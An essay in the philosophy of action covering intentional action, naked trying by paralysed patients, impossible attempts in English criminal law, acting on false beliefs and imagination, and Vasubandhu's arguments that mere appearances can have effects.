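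This case seems to show that an agent can do something intentionally without knowing that she is doing it. Many philosophers have defended weaker claims about what agents know. Davidson held that an agent must know what she is doing under at least one description, so the man at the desk must know that he is making copies, or at least that he is moving his hand. Others require only belief, or say that people *normally* know what they are doing, or that they know what they are trying to do. Anscombe thought that a person could know about something public, such as the filling of a cistern, in the direct way that people usually know only their own minds. The closer the weaker claims come to being only about the agent's mind, the easier they are to defend, but the more they lose of this remarkable idea.

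The paralysed woman does not meet even Davidson's modest requirement. She thinks she is moving her hand, but she isn't. At most, she knows that she is trying.

### Intending what one believes impossible

If a prowler turned on the light before the woman could, her desire would be satisfied but her intention would not. Ludwig explains in *Let me go and try* that part of the content of an intention is that the intention itself should bring about what the agent intends. Kant eventually found something similar in wishes, but a person who only wishes for light doesn't expect her wish to produce it and will be content however the light comes on.

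An intention also requires things of a person before it is time to act. Michael Bratman, who made this central to his theory, points out that someone who intends to spend a holiday in Daytona Beach has to work out how long to stay and where to sleep. She can't keep reconsidering whether to go, or there would be no point in booking a room. Someone who merely wishes she could go doesn't have to do any of this. But Davidson noticed that a man can intend to build a squirrel house without ever building it, trying to build it or taking any step towards it. He really has the intention, even though it has had no effect on the world.

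It is harder to say whether someone can intend to do something she believes is impossible. Davidson thought that people can intend to do things they are unsure they can do, but "perhaps" not things they are fairly sure they will fail to do. Ludwig considers a man who is convinced he can't lift a certain stone and wants to prove it. The man can sensibly try to lift the stone, but according to an argument Ludwig adapts from Hornsby, he can't sensibly *intend* to lift it, because the only rational point of intending something is to make it more likely. If the argument is right, people can try to do things they don't intend to do.

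Ludwig denies that intentions have only this one use. If the man needs to try, and nobody can try without intending, then he has a reason to intend to lift the stone, even though it won't move. Ludwig thinks people would hesitate to say "I intend to lift it" because listeners would assume they had some hope of success. Frederick Adams doubts that the man is trying to lift the stone at all. Perhaps he is only heaving with all his strength to show that it will stay where it is.

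A similar case involves money. Suppose someone will pay a woman a million euros if she tries to run a mile in under five minutes, whether or not she succeeds. She has an excellent reason to try and, it seems, no reason to finish in under five minutes. Ludwig gives the same answer as before, that she has a reason to intend it because trying requires it. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle suggests that forming an intention for such a reason may be harder than it sounds. A billionaire offers a fortune to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make them ill for a day. They will have earned the money before the time for drinking, so they will have no reason to drink. Kavka doubts that anyone who sees this can form the intention. The runner is in a better position because she has to run to earn the money.

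Bratman's argument for separating trying from intending uses a pair of video games. A player guides a missile towards a target with each hand. The games are linked so that she can't hit both targets, and a hit on either one shuts down the other game. Bratman says that she is trying to hit each target, and that this is a sensible way to play. But she can't sensibly intend to hit each one, because that would commit her to hitting both, which she knows is impossible. Ludwig replies that she is guiding two missiles and trying to hit one target *or* the other. This is consistent but slightly strained, because she would naturally say that she is trying to hit the left target with her left hand.

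If Ludwig is right, an agent can intend an outcome that she is certain will never be real. Her action will still have a point, since it may win her a fortune or prove something to a friend. But in these examples the point comes from a different outcome, which has to be real, or at least she has to think it will be.

### Patients who tried to move

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James discussed some patients of Dr Landry and Professor Strümpell who were very like the paralysed woman. Ruben describes their case in *The Physical Action Theory of Trying*. The patient has no sensation in one limb and can't tell where it is or whether it is moving. While he is blindfolded, one person asks him to move the limb and another holds it down. He can't feel the pressure and believes he has moved the limb. When the blindfold comes off, he is surprised to find that he hasn't.

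In these cases some of the patient's muscles contract. In total paralysis none do, and the only activity is in the brain. James wrote, "The volition occurs, but the hand remains as still as the table."

Philosophers call this *naked trying* because the person tries but performs no action. The main evidence for it is the patient's surprise. Ruben argues that if the patient had only intended to move the limb, he would have no reason to be surprised, since people often fail to act on their intentions through weakness or inertia. Ruben concludes that the patient must also have tried to move it.

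A sceptic could reply that the patient only *believes* that he tried, and that this false belief would leave him just as surprised. Ruben answers that anyone who believes he has tried to do something has in fact tried. He doesn't defend this principle in detail, but he challenges its opponents to explain how an otherwise rational person could be wrong about it. The challenge is reasonable, but the case for naked trying still rests on a strong claim about self-knowledge, and the carbon-copy and cistern examples have already made other claims of that sort look doubtful.

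The patient could have tried to move without feeling any effort. James denied that people can sense the commands their brains send to their muscles, but he still thought that paralysed people try. Ruben quotes a medical report of a patient who could not move their fingers and knew what they were trying to do, but felt no effort.

### What trying is

Brian O'Shaughnessy believed that every intentional action, even an easy one, involves trying. Someone watching a man at a door that she suspects is locked can say that she doesn't know whether he will open it, but that he will at least try. She seems to be right even if the door is unlocked and opens at once. There could be an observer like this for any intentional action, so O'Shaughnessy concluded that people try whenever they act intentionally. It sounds odd to say "he tried to open the door" of someone who simply opened it, but that may be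 because the speaker would be saying less than she knows.

Ludwig is not sure the argument works. Suppose he decides one Saturday to lie in bed for an extra half hour, and a friend who thinks he has a compulsion to get up early says that he is trying to lie in bed. The friend has good grounds for saying so, but it still doesn't sound true to Ludwig. He does not think much depends on this, because "try" may have one use that implies difficulty and another that doesn't.

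Whether James's patient acted depends on what kind of thing trying is. In an early paper, O'Shaughnessy identified trying with willing, which he counted as an action that forms part of larger actions such as raising an arm. If he was right, the patient did act, because he willed his arm to move. Hornsby also took trying to be an event inside the agent, but she wrote in *Actions* that "even if all actions are tryings, not all tryings are actions". In her view, the patient tried to move his arm but did not act.

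The opposite approach is to look for trying in the outside world. If the woman tries to light the room by flipping the switch, perhaps her trying is her flipping the switch. Ruben has two arguments against this. In the first, a man tries to stop a flood by lowering a barrier with one hand while closing a sluice with the other. He makes one attempt but performs two actions, and one thing can't be identical with two. The attempt might be identical with the two actions combined, but then leaving out either one would have made it a different attempt. Ruben finds this implausible. Two historians can disagree about whether Edmund Hillary's attempt on Everest included forging a route through the Khumbu Icefall and still be talking about the same attempt.

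Ruben's other argument is that a naked trying has no physical action to be identical with. George Wilson and Timothy Cleveland suggested that the paralysed man does perform one, some electrical and chemical activity in his brain, which he intends to raise his arm without knowing what it is. Ruben replies that people may well fire their neurons unintentionally, just as Davidson's agent unintentionally alerts the prowler. But alerting the prowler counts as an action only because it is the same action as flipping the switch, which the agent does intentionally. The paralysed man hasn't done anything intentional that could make the activity in his brain count as his action.

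On Ruben's own theory, which Ludwig summarises, a person tries to do something if she would do it intentionally, given the same attitudes, enough skill and nothing in the way. The theory does not treat trying as an event. The paralysed woman counts as having tried to flip the switch because she would have flipped it if she had not been paralysed.

Ludwig also thinks that there is no such thing as a trying, though people do try to do things. "She tried to open the door" is short for "she did something with the intention of opening the door", and "did something" stands in for whatever verb fits the case. She may have turned the handle or kicked the door. He finds some support in grammar, since English speakers can talk about a man's violent opening of a door but not about his violent trying to open it. This suggests that "trying" does not name a kind of event.

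This works well for doors but less well for a man who tries to wiggle his ears and can't, because he doesn't seem to do anything with the intention of wiggling them. Ludwig's solution is that "do" covers more than action, since snoring, falling down and getting sunburnt are all answers to the question of what someone was doing. The man has begun to carry out an intention, which is something he does in this wide sense, although he performs no action. Merely having the intention or preparing to act on it would not count as trying, so someone who has only bought paint for his house has not yet tried to paint it.

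Gideon Yaffe sets a more definite requirement in *Attempts* (2010), a book on philosophy and criminal law. As Ruben reports his view, a person tries only if her intention causes some event on the path that normally leads to the action. On this view, if a paralysed patient's intention causes a nerve to release acetylcholine, the chemical that normally makes the muscle contract, she has tried even if the muscle doesn't respond.

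| View | Does the paralysed woman try? | Does she act? | What has to be real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Shaughnessy's early view | Yes | Yes, by willing | An act of will |
| Hornsby | Yes | No | An event of trying inside her |
| Wilson and Cleveland | Yes | Yes | Brain activity that she performs |
| Ruben | Yes | No | Attitudes on which she would have acted if nothing had stood in the way |
| Yaffe | Yes, if her intention sets something off | No | A physical effect of her intention |
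| Ludwig | Yes, if she has begun to carry out her intention | No | The beginning of its execution |

Now suppose her intention has no effects at all, not even the firing of a nerve. Yaffe would have to say she has not tried. Ludwig would probably agree, because an intention she has begun to carry out must have led to something. On Ruben's theory she may still have tried, since what she *would* have done does not depend on what her intention actually caused. O'Shaughnessy could say she had performed an act of will, but Ludwig finds this view the least believable. He says people generally know what they intend, and he finds no intentions in himself to perform acts of will.

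Trying may also require something of the world outside the agent. Ludwig imagines someone who once saw a man flap his arms in front of a door just before it happened to open. He goes to the door and flaps his own arms. He would say he is trying to open it, but an onlooker might think that flapping has too little to do with doors to count as an attempt. It makes sense to say that Jack tried to find the Fountain of Youth, which doesn't exist, because a search can go ahead without its object. It is puzzling to say that he tried to start a car when there was no car, since starting a car seems to require one. Ludwig leaves the matter open, but courts have had to decide cases of this kind.

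### Impossible attempts in English law

Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, which applies in England and Wales, a person is guilty of an attempt if he intends to commit an offence and does something more than merely preparatory to committing it. He can be guilty even if the facts make the offence impossible, and courts should judge his intention by the facts as he believed them to be.

In *Anderton v Ryan* (1985), a woman bought a video recorder and told the police that she believed it was stolen, but the prosecution could not show that it was. The House of Lords, then the highest court, decided that she had not attempted to handle stolen goods. The majority reasoned that she had done everything she set out to do, that her actions were innocent, and that her mistaken belief could not make them a crime.

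The Lords overruled *Anderton v Ryan* a year later in *R v Shivpuri* (1986). Pyare Shivpuri had been dealing with a powder that he believed was an illegal drug, but it was harmless vegetable matter. The Lords upheld his conviction for an attempt. Lord Bridge, who had been in the majority in the earlier case, now thought that calling an act "objectively innocent" was no help with attempts. A thief's reaching into an empty pocket is also innocent if we ignore what he hoped to find there.

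The two defendants' positions differed slightly. Ryan would presumably have been happy to learn that her recorder was not stolen, since she would still have had a recorder, but a man who means to deal in drugs has failed if the powder is harmless. Her intention may not have required stolen goods to succeed, whereas his surely required drugs. Under *Shivpuri* this difference is irrelevant, because the act would have been a crime if the facts had been as each defendant believed.

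The law still requires more than Yaffe's account of trying does. On Yaffe's view, a paralysed thief whose hand never leaves his side may have tried to steal a wallet, if his intention reached his nerves. But the Act requires him to have done something, and he would hardly have gone beyond preparation. The law also requires a smuggler to believe that he is carrying drugs, even if the drugs need not be real. A man who carries snuff through customs, knowing what it is but pretending to himself that it is heroin, has not attempted to smuggle anything.

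## Acting on what is false and on what is only imagined

Something unreal can move an agent because she mistakenly believes in it, or because she imagines it without believing in it. Pyare Shivpuri dealt in a harmless powder because he believed it was a drug. A man who carries snuff through customs and pretends to himself that it is heroin may sweat and avoid the officers' eyes as a real smuggler would, even though he knows it is snuff.

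Mistakes raise a question about reasons. People usually explain what they are doing by mentioning a fact, such as that the dog needs a walk. If somebody has just taken the dog out without its owner knowing, the dog doesn't need a walk, but the owner still seems to be putting on her coat for a reason.

### Thin ice

Hornsby (2007), in *A disjunctive conception of acting for reasons*, describes two skaters on a pond. Edna keeps to the edge because the ice in the middle is thin. Edmund keeps to the edge because a normally reliable friend has told him that the ice in the middle is thin. The friend doesn't know how thick the ice is and just wants to keep Edmund out of the middle.

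Suppose the ice is thick, so Edmund is avoiding a danger that doesn't exist. On one account, his reason is his state of *believing* that the ice is thin. Philosophers call this view *psychologism*, and the best-known version is Davidson's, in which a reason is a belief paired with a desire. An advantage of the view is that nothing unreal has to move Edmund, because his state of mind exists whether the ice is thick or thin.

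But Edmund is thinking about the ice, not about his state of mind. Hornsby contrasts a woman who calls the police because, as she would put it, someone is following her, with a man who suspects he is paranoid and goes to a doctor because he *believes* someone is constantly following him. The man's reason is a fact about his own mind, but most reasons are like the woman's, which is about a stranger in the street.

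Alvarez (2018), in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, makes the same point about Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into believing her unfaithful. At the end of the play he learns the truth and despairs. If his reason for killing her had been that he believed her unfaithful, his despair would be puzzling, since he did believe it. His despair makes sense because he discovers that he was wrong about Desdemona.

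A supporter of psychologism can point out that thin ice could not have been Edmund's reason unless he had believed the ice was thin. Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'*, replies that a shopper must have money to pay with it, but she pays with the money, not with her having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sets out a further objection from Jonathan Dancy. People sometimes act for good reasons, so the reasons that move them must be the kind of thing that can count in favour of an action. Thin ice counts in favour of staying at the edge, but a mental state usually doesn't count in favour of anything. *Was Sally's reason for running from the bear that she thought it was chasing her?* finds an effective case against saying that Sally's reason was that she believed the bear was chasing her, but also "a pretty good case" for saying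 so.

Dancy holds that Edmund's reason is *what* he believes, namely that the ice is thin, even though it isn't. On this view, a merely represented fact can be an agent's reason just as a real one can. This is hard to state without sounding inconsistent. In one of Alvarez's examples, Ellie pushes you because she thinks you are treading on her foot, but you aren't. It is odd to say that her reason is that you are treading on her foot, although you aren't, but not odd to say that she *believes* you are, although you aren't.

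In his book *Practical Reality*, Dancy accepted that a falsehood could explain an action. Most philosophers reject this, because an explanation seems to be true only if what it cites is true. In 2014 he proposed instead that what explains Othello's act is the fact *that he did it for the reason that* Desdemona had been unfaithful. On this view, Othello could have acted for that reason even if she was faithful. Alvarez finds this only marginally less paradoxical.

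Alvarez proposes instead that Edmund has only an *apparent* reason, which is no more a reason than a fake Vermeer is a Vermeer. She distinguishes the reason that explains an action from the reason that motivates it. The fact that Edmund believes the ice is thin explains why he stays at the edge. He is motivated by the supposed thinness of the ice, which he treats as a reason although it isn't one.

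Hornsby disagrees with Alvarez here and is closer to Dancy. In her example, Ann has mistakenly told Sam that the café where they are meeting is on Beech Street. An onlooker who doesn't know where the café is can still give Sam's reason for heading to Beech Street. There is no reason for Sam to go there, but he *has* one, in a sense in which a bridge with a structural flaw never has a reason to collapse. Alvarez can agree that Sam's walk makes sense in a way that the bridge's collapse does not, and still deny that a falsehood was his reason.

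This part of the dispute may be largely about the word "reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that whether a falsehood can be a reason depends on which feature of reasons is central. It can't be one if reasons are mainly things that explain, or that settle what people ought to do, but it can if they are mainly premises that people reason from. Dancy, Hornsby and Alvarez agree that what Edmund believes about the ice can move him even though it is false. Only on psychologism is the thing that moves him always real, because it is his state of believing rather than anything about the ice.

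### When the belief happens to be true

In Hornsby's own version of the story, the ice really is thin, although the friend who said so didn't know it. Edmund's belief is now true, and there is a good reason for him to stay at the edge. But the thinness of the ice still isn't why he stays, since he would have stayed on his friend's word even if the ice had been thick. Hornsby concludes that a fact can be the reason for which someone acts only if she knows it. She calls her account *disjunctive* because it allows for two cases. Someone who acts on a belief either knows it is true, in which case the fact itself is her reason, or merely believes it.

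Dustin Locke challenges this with a driver who sees a real barn in a district full of barn façades. Many philosophers would say that the driver doesn't know it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. Locke argues that the driver may still be guided by the fact that it is a barn when he drives towards it. Even if Locke is right about the driver, he may not be right about Edmund, because the driver can see the barn, while nothing connects Edmund to the ice in the middle of the pond.

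A false belief can also limit what an agent does. Hornsby describes Maja, who has read a notice about a child's lost rabbit. In one version, she sees a rabbit and runs after it. In another, she hallucinates a rabbit and runs in the same direction. In both she runs because she believes that a rabbit is there, but only in the first can we also say that she runs because a rabbit is there, or that she runs *towards the rabbit*. In the second there is no rabbit to run towards, though she still runs on purpose.

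### A banana for a telephone

A small child holds a banana to her ear like a telephone and says hello to her grandmother. She is pretending, not making a mistake like Edmund's, and a minute later she may peel the banana and eat it.

Her behaviour is a problem for philosophers who explain actions by beliefs and desires. They hold that people do what they believe will get them what they want, and she doesn't believe that anyone can hear her through a banana. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich solve the problem by proposing that she wants to behave as if the banana were a telephone, and believes, correctly, that talking into it is a way of doing so. If they are right, she gets exactly what she wants even though the telephone is imaginary, because she really does behave as if she had one.

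The desire that Nichols and Stich describe has odd results if taken literally, because a child who found that a banana really was a telephone would probably run to tell her parents. They can reply that the child wants to behave as people do with ordinary telephones. A more serious worry is that their description fits an actor rehearsing a phone call better than a child absorbed in a pretend one. The actor cares how closely his behaviour resembles a real call, whereas the child seems to be thinking about the grandmother she is pretending to call.

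David Velleman's account fits the absorbed child better. He holds that imagining can move her directly, without a desire to behave *as if* anything were so. But someone who imagines a fire while reading a novel doesn't run out of the house, so we need to explain why imagining moves people only sometimes. We also need to explain why a child who offers her teddy a wooden block as a biscuit, and then pretends to eat some herself, stops before biting the wood.

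Part of the answer may be that pretending also requires beliefs. Van Leeuwen, in *Imagination and Action*, compares belief and imagination to two maps that a person uses at once. A child who pretends that a sofa is a spaceship still believes that it is made of fabric and wood and stands in the living room, and she relies on these beliefs when she climbs onto it. Similarly, the child with the biscuit knows that it is wood, which explains why she doesn't bite it but not why she wanted to play.

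Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, and later Tyler Doggett and Andy Egan, suggest that imagination has its own counterpart of desire. Just as the child imagines that she has a telephone without believing it, she "wants" to reach her grandmother without really wanting to. Her grandmother may even be in the next room. The imaginary want explains why the child dials and talks, when she could have imagined a telephone and left it ringing. The reader of the novel, in turn, may sit still because she imagines the fire without having the imaginary want to escape it.

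This account requires an extra kind of mental state, which Peter Langland-Hassan thinks philosophers can do without. According to Van Leeuwen, Langland-Hassan argues that pretending doesn't require even a special attitude of imagining, and that conditional beliefs and ordinary desires are enough. For instance, the child might believe that if this were a telephone, she would hold it to her ear and say hello, and want to do what she would do then. Van Leeuwen thinks this leaves out too much of the mind. Langland-Hassan's proposal has the merit of using only states that everyone already accepts, but it brings back the worry about the actor, since the child again seems to be matching her behaviour to a description.

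These theories differ on whether the child acts on an imagined outcome. On Nichols and Stich's theory and Langland-Hassan's, she aims at something real that she can bring about with a banana. If she has an imaginary counterpart of desire, the outcome it concerns, her grandmother's answering, happens only in the game.

### The height of a dog

Imagination also guides people who aren't pretending. Van Leeuwen describes a man called Frank who goes to a shelter to adopt a dog. When the keeper asks how big a dog he wants, he pictures one beside him, too big for his lap but small enough to share the couch. "About this big," he says, holding his hand two feet off the floor, where he imagines the dog's back.

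Frank is trying to tell the keeper what size of dog he is looking for, not playing a game in which a dog is present. He succeeds if the keeper understands the gesture, even if the shelter has no dogs of that size and he goes home alone.

Van Leeuwen explains this by distinguishing mental images from the attitudes people take to them. A man crossing his bedroom in the dark pictures where an unseen armchair is and steers around it. Because he believes the chair is there, his picture is part of a belief. When someone strokes an imaginary cat, an equally vivid picture is part of make-believe. An image can therefore guide either kind of movement, much as the sight of a cup guides a person's hand toward it without the person forming a series of beliefs about how many inches away it is.

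Van Leeuwen cites the game Simon Says as further evidence that such guidance can be direct. Players should copy the leader only when they hear "Simon says", but they often copy a movement without hearing the words, even though they know the rules and want to win. He thinks that what they see controls their movements without going through their beliefs and desires, and that images can do the same. The game is less direct evidence for the claim about images, because the players are watching a real person.

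An image can also determine which action someone performs. Suppose you have seen an animal whose name you don't know, and you show a friend its size with your hands. Whether you are showing the size of a groundhog or of a porcupine depends on which one you are picturing, even if your hands move in exactly the same way. Maja needed a rabbit in front of her to run towards it, but you can show how big a porcupine was without having one in the room. On this description, you do need to have seen one. Frank, by contrast, may never have met a dog like the one he pictures.

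### The eyes in the photograph

Suppose a woman gouges the eyes out of a photograph of someone she hates. Rosalind Hursthouse calls actions like this *arational*. She thinks people do them intentionally, in the grip of an emotion, but not for a reason. The woman doesn't believe she is hurting her enemy, and she need not believe the damage will do any good. Hitting a washing machine that won't start is a milder example.

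The belief-desire reply is that she wants to gouge out the eyes in the photograph and believes she is doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* lists Michael Smith and Alfred Mele among the philosophers who have discussed Hursthouse's claim critically. The reply is correct, since she isn't tearing at the paper by accident, but it doesn't explain why anyone would want to do this to a piece of paper. Her hatred explains both the desire and her choice of the eyes, but Hursthouse can say that an emotion that explains a desire is not yet a reason for what the person did.

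Van Leeuwen holds that imagining combines with desire to produce some expressive actions that mimic other actions. The person scratching the photograph really wants to hurt her enemy, and perhaps she imagines doing so as her nails go through the paper. If so, her imagining helps explain why only this photograph will do. It is less plausible that every such action works this way, since someone who kicks a washing machine may not be imagining anything.

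In either case she has ruined a photograph. If she wanted to do that, she has succeeded. If she wanted to injure her enemy, she has failed, and she probably knew she would. Her want is then a wish like those that troubled Kant, and she has acted on it knowing that the act can't fulfil it.

### Imagining as something a person does

Besides causing or guiding bodily action, imagining may itself be an action. Hyman gave the example of running through a tune in one's head, which his definition of action didn't allow for, although something does seem to change in the mind of someone who does this deliberately.

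*Imagining as a Skillful Mental Action* argues that to imagine actively is to construct a representation, and choose what it represents, in order to carry out some project. In the game "the floor is lava", for example, one player throws a cushion on the floor, and another imagines a rock rising out of the lava so that the game can go on. The second player knows what she is imagining and why without observing herself, which the paper likens to Anscombe's practical knowledge. When an image comes to mind unbidden, the person isn't actively imagining, because she isn't using the image for anything.

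This fits the player in the game better than someone whose mind is wandering. The paper counts mind-wandering as an imaginative project too, and gives the example of a bored head of department who should be reading expense reports. He may know that he is imagining being somewhere else, but it is less obvious that he chose the details of the scene, such as the beach, the weather and his companions, as a means to an end.

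McGinn, in *Agency and Imagination*, also counts imagining as a type of action but argues that it has an unusual structure. A paralysed person can try to move her finger and fail. McGinn doesn't see how anyone could try to imagine a red patch and fail, so he denies that imagining divides into trying and succeeding. If he is right, it is hard to call the image an *effect* of the act, because there is no earlier attempt to cause it.

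He seems to overlook people with aphantasia, who can't form visual images. They may try to picture a red patch and get nothing. Other people fail in smaller ways, for example when they try to picture a friend's face and get only the hair. These failures suggest that trying to form an image is different from having one, and that a successful attempt causes the image. The image is then a real effect, although it is inside the agent and what it depicts may not exist.

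McGinn also says that nobody can act immorally in imagination, because no one else is affected. The people imagined are unaffected, but it is not obvious that the person imagining them is. Kant thought that empty longing could wear out the heart.

### Which outcomes are only imagined

McGinn suggests that every action may begin with some kind of imagining, including the brain's unconscious representation of an upcoming movement. He treats this as an empirical question. If "imagining" is understood this broadly, every action has an imaginative cause, and the term no longer distinguishes Frank's action from scratching one's nose. Van Leeuwen makes the narrower claim that people need imagination to choose between options, because they must think of a possible action before they can choose it.

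A better way to sort the cases is to ask what would count as failure. Frank fails if the keeper brings out a Great Dane, and the man in the dark bedroom fails if he hits the armchair. Both are performing ordinary actions with real aims, guided partly by images. The person with the photograph fails to damage it if the paper is too tough, and she is acting on a real object whatever she may be imagining. Edmund, Othello and the hallucinating Maja don't belong with these cases, because they aren't imagining anything in the relevant sense. Maja wants to catch a real rabbit, so she fails if there isn't one.

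The child with the banana is harder to classify. She hasn't failed if nobody actually answers, since she never expected anyone to. On Nichols and Stich's theory, she would fail only if she couldn't carry on the performance, perhaps because her brother had eaten the banana. She is then like Frank, and her imagining is just part of the cause of a real action. But if imagination has its own counterpart of desire, she also has an aim that only an imagined outcome can satisfy, and her grandmother's answering in the game satisfies it. She would then be the one clear example here of someone acting on an outcome that is only imagined, though she would still need a real hand to hold the banana.

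When the woman stands in the doorway and pictures the room lit, she may want only to picture it. If so, she succeeds as soon as the image forms. She has produced the real image she set out to produce, even though the light in it is unreal.

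## Whether mere appearances can have effects: Vasubandhu and his critics

A person in a dark room can't read by the light of a lamp she imagines, and she can read by a dreamed lamp only within the dream. The natural explanation is that real lamps have effects that imagined and dreamed lamps lack. Vasubandhu, an Indian Buddhist philosopher of the fourth or fifth century, had to address this explanation because he held that what people experience while awake is also only appearance.

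Vasubandhu defends this claim in his *Twenty Verses*, a short work with his own prose commentary (translated in Silk 2016, *Materials Toward the Study of Vasubandhu's Viṁśikā (I)*). He quotes a scripture that calls the whole world of rebirth "mind-only" and explains that "only" rules out external objects. In his view, a cognition looks like an external object, just as people with a certain eye disease see hairs that aren't there.

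Scholars dispute whether Vasubandhu's view is full idealism, the view that nothing exists outside minds. In *Mere Perception in Vasubandhu’s Twenty Verses*, Waldron (2023) thinks that Vasubandhu is correcting the assumption that people passively receive the world as it is. On this reading, people's faculties and habits help construct the objects they seem to find, but this doesn't mean that there is no world or that only mind is real. In *Studies in Yogācāra-Vijñānavāda idealism I*, Kellner and Taber (2014) discuss a similar reading by Claus Oetke, on which Vasubandhu shows only that the things people experience are not material bodies. There could still be material bodies that nobody experiences.

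Kellner and Taber defend the idealist reading. They think Vasubandhu looks for evidence of external objects in inference, scripture and perception, finds none, and lets the reader conclude that there are no such objects. Physicists reasoned similarly when they gave up the aether, the supposed medium of light, after careful experiments failed to detect it. But the later Buddhist logician Dharmakīrti rejected this form of argument, because a fire may be burning behind a mountain when nobody has any evidence of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu* interprets Vasubandhu as an idealist about everything language can describe, but not about ultimate reality, which he thinks only buddhas know.

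### Four demands

In the second verse, an opponent makes four demands. The first two are to explain why things appear in a fixed place and at a fixed time. If no village is really there, why does a traveller see one in this place and at this time, rather than everywhere and always? The third is to explain why everyone present sees the village, whereas only a person with eye disease sees the hairs that the disease makes appear.

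The fourth demand concerns *causal efficacy*, which here means a thing's power to do what things of its kind do. Dream food doesn't satisfy hunger, and a dream weapon doesn't wound anyone. Hattori, in *Realism and the Philosophy of Consciousness-Only*, notes that someone bitten by a snake in a dream doesn't wake up with poison in her body.

An orderly enough illusion could meet the first three demands, since they concern only where, when and to whom things appear. The fourth is harder and matters more to an agent. A hungry man wants bread that will feed him, and he would not settle for the appearance of a loaf, however reliably it stayed on the table.

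Vasubandhu answers the first two demands by pointing out that even in a dream, a garden appears in one place and at one time. For the third, he cites the hungry ghosts of Buddhist belief, who because of similar past deeds all see a river of pus where, in Hattori's account, clean water flows. One example is enough to meet each demand, because the opponent has claimed that mere appearances can't behave in these ways.

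### An effect that outlasts the dream

Vasubandhu answers the fourth demand with the example of a wet dream. A man dreams of having sex, and he ejaculates although nobody is with him. Unlike the snake's poison, this effect is still there when he wakes up.

It is less clear what caused the emission. The dream was a real event even though the lover in it never existed, so the example may show only that a real experience can have effects, which the opponent has no reason to deny. When a man shudders at the thought of a snake, nobody concludes that the absent snake affected him. The opponent might even say that arousal in the sleeper's body caused both the dream and the emission.

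The dreamed lover also does only a small part of what real lovers do; she can't become pregnant, for example. Dreamed food might make a sleeper's mouth water, but it won't nourish him. Since the opponent asked for food that does what food does, he can fairly object that one effect is not enough.

Vasubandhu could accept that the dream, rather than the lover, caused the emission. In his earlier *Treasury of the Abhidharma*, as the Stanford entry on him explains, he held that everything real has causes and effects, and that anything without them is only a mental construct. When people see, smell and taste milk, the separate sensory impressions are real, and "milk" is a concept they build out of them. By this standard, the dreaming produces all the effects attributed to the dream lover. Vasubandhu could say the same about a waking meal, in which the experience of eating leads to the experience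 of being full and no external bread is necessary.

So the distinction between an unreal object and a real experience does not refute Vasubandhu. He still needs to explain why eating removes hunger in waking life but not in dreams, and the example of emission during a dream does not help with that.

### The guardians of hell

Vasubandhu's other example is meant to satisfy all four demands at once. Buddhists of his time believed in hells where guardians torment people who have done wrong. All the inmates see the guardians, in a particular place and at a particular time, and the guardians hurt them. Yet Vasubandhu claims the guardians don't exist.

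Vasubandhu's opponent asks why the guardians of hell can't be real. Vasubandhu replies that they don't suffer as beings born in hell do. If they were inmates torturing one another, no one could tell inmates from guardians, and creatures of equal size and strength would not be so frightened of each other. He adds that the ground in hell is burning iron, so anyone who felt its heat would be in too much pain to torture others. The opponent points out that animals can be born in heaven, so perhaps other outsiders can be born in hell. Vasubandhu answers that the animals in heaven earned their place and enjoy it, while the guardians feel none of hell's pain.

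The opponent then suggests that the inmates' past deeds produce pieces of matter that look like guardians and wave their arms. Vasubandhu asks why the deeds should produce matter when they could produce the appearance directly. Everyone in the debate agrees that a deed leaves a trace in the mind of the person who did it, so it would be simpler if the result occurred there too.

Readers who don't believe in these hells can treat them as a thought experiment about a hallucination that many people share. The example works better for pain than it would for food, because a person can suffer terribly without a wound, while a starving man needs nourishment as well as a feeling of fullness.

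The guardians may not cause the suffering, however. Vasubandhu says that they torture the inmates but explains this by the inmates' own past deeds. If those deeds produce both the sight of a guardian and the pain, then the guardian may accompany the pain without causing it, as a knife's shadow accompanies a wound. If the sight of a raised club causes terror, then an appearance does have an effect, but it has that effect as an experience, just as the dream did. Either way, a guardian has no mind and intends nothing, so the inmates suffer torture without anyone in hell inflicting it.

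### Atoms and footsteps

These examples show at most that experience could go on without external objects. Vasubandhu also argues that the idea of such objects is incoherent. Suppose they consist of atoms, which have no parts. An atom surrounded by six others must have six different sides for them to touch, so it has parts. If it has no sides, all seven atoms are in the same place, and a heap of atoms is no bigger than one.

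If the ground were instead a single undivided thing, a walker would cross all of it with his first step, because there would be no further part to reach. Since walking takes more than one step, Vasubandhu concludes that the ground must have parts, which leads back to the problem about atoms.

The argument about atoms assumes that they fill space and touch at their surfaces. Someone who thinks the smallest particles are points that repel each other at a distance can reject this assumption. The argument still explains why Vasubandhu would not accept both the experiences and the objects, as his opponent wants him to.

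### Deeds done asleep

Buddhists believe that good and bad deeds bring pleasant and painful results, often in later lives. An objector in the commentary on verse 18 asks why, if waking experience has no external objects either, deeds done in dreams don't bring the same results as deeds done awake. A man who dreams that he has murdered someone doesn't seem to deserve what a murderer deserves, and the obvious reason is that nobody has died.

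Vasubandhu gives a different reason. In Silk's translation, the results differ because sloth overpowers the dreamer's mind, not because there is no real victim. Vasubandhu says only that the results are not the same, so a dreamed murder might still have some bad result.

His answer depends on a Buddhist account of deeds. In the *Treasury*, Vasubandhu defines a deed as intention, which is a deed of the mind, and what intention produces, which are deeds of body and speech. The Sanskrit word for intention, *cetanā*, covers any directing of the mind towards something, not only being settled on a course of action. In *Explanation of the Establishment of Action*, he identifies a bodily deed with the intention that moves the body, so even a bodily deed is really mental.

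On this account, the woman in the dark room has done her deed whether or not the bulb lights. Davidson thought that an agent's contribution ends with the movement of her body and that the rest is up to nature. Vasubandhu places the limit of that contribution further inward, close to the acts of will in O'Shaughnessy's early theory. He also gives every deed a real effect, because it leaves a trace in the doer's mind that later causes some of her experiences. But this is usually not the effect she was aiming at. The woman wants light to find her newspaper, and a happier rebirth would not provide it.

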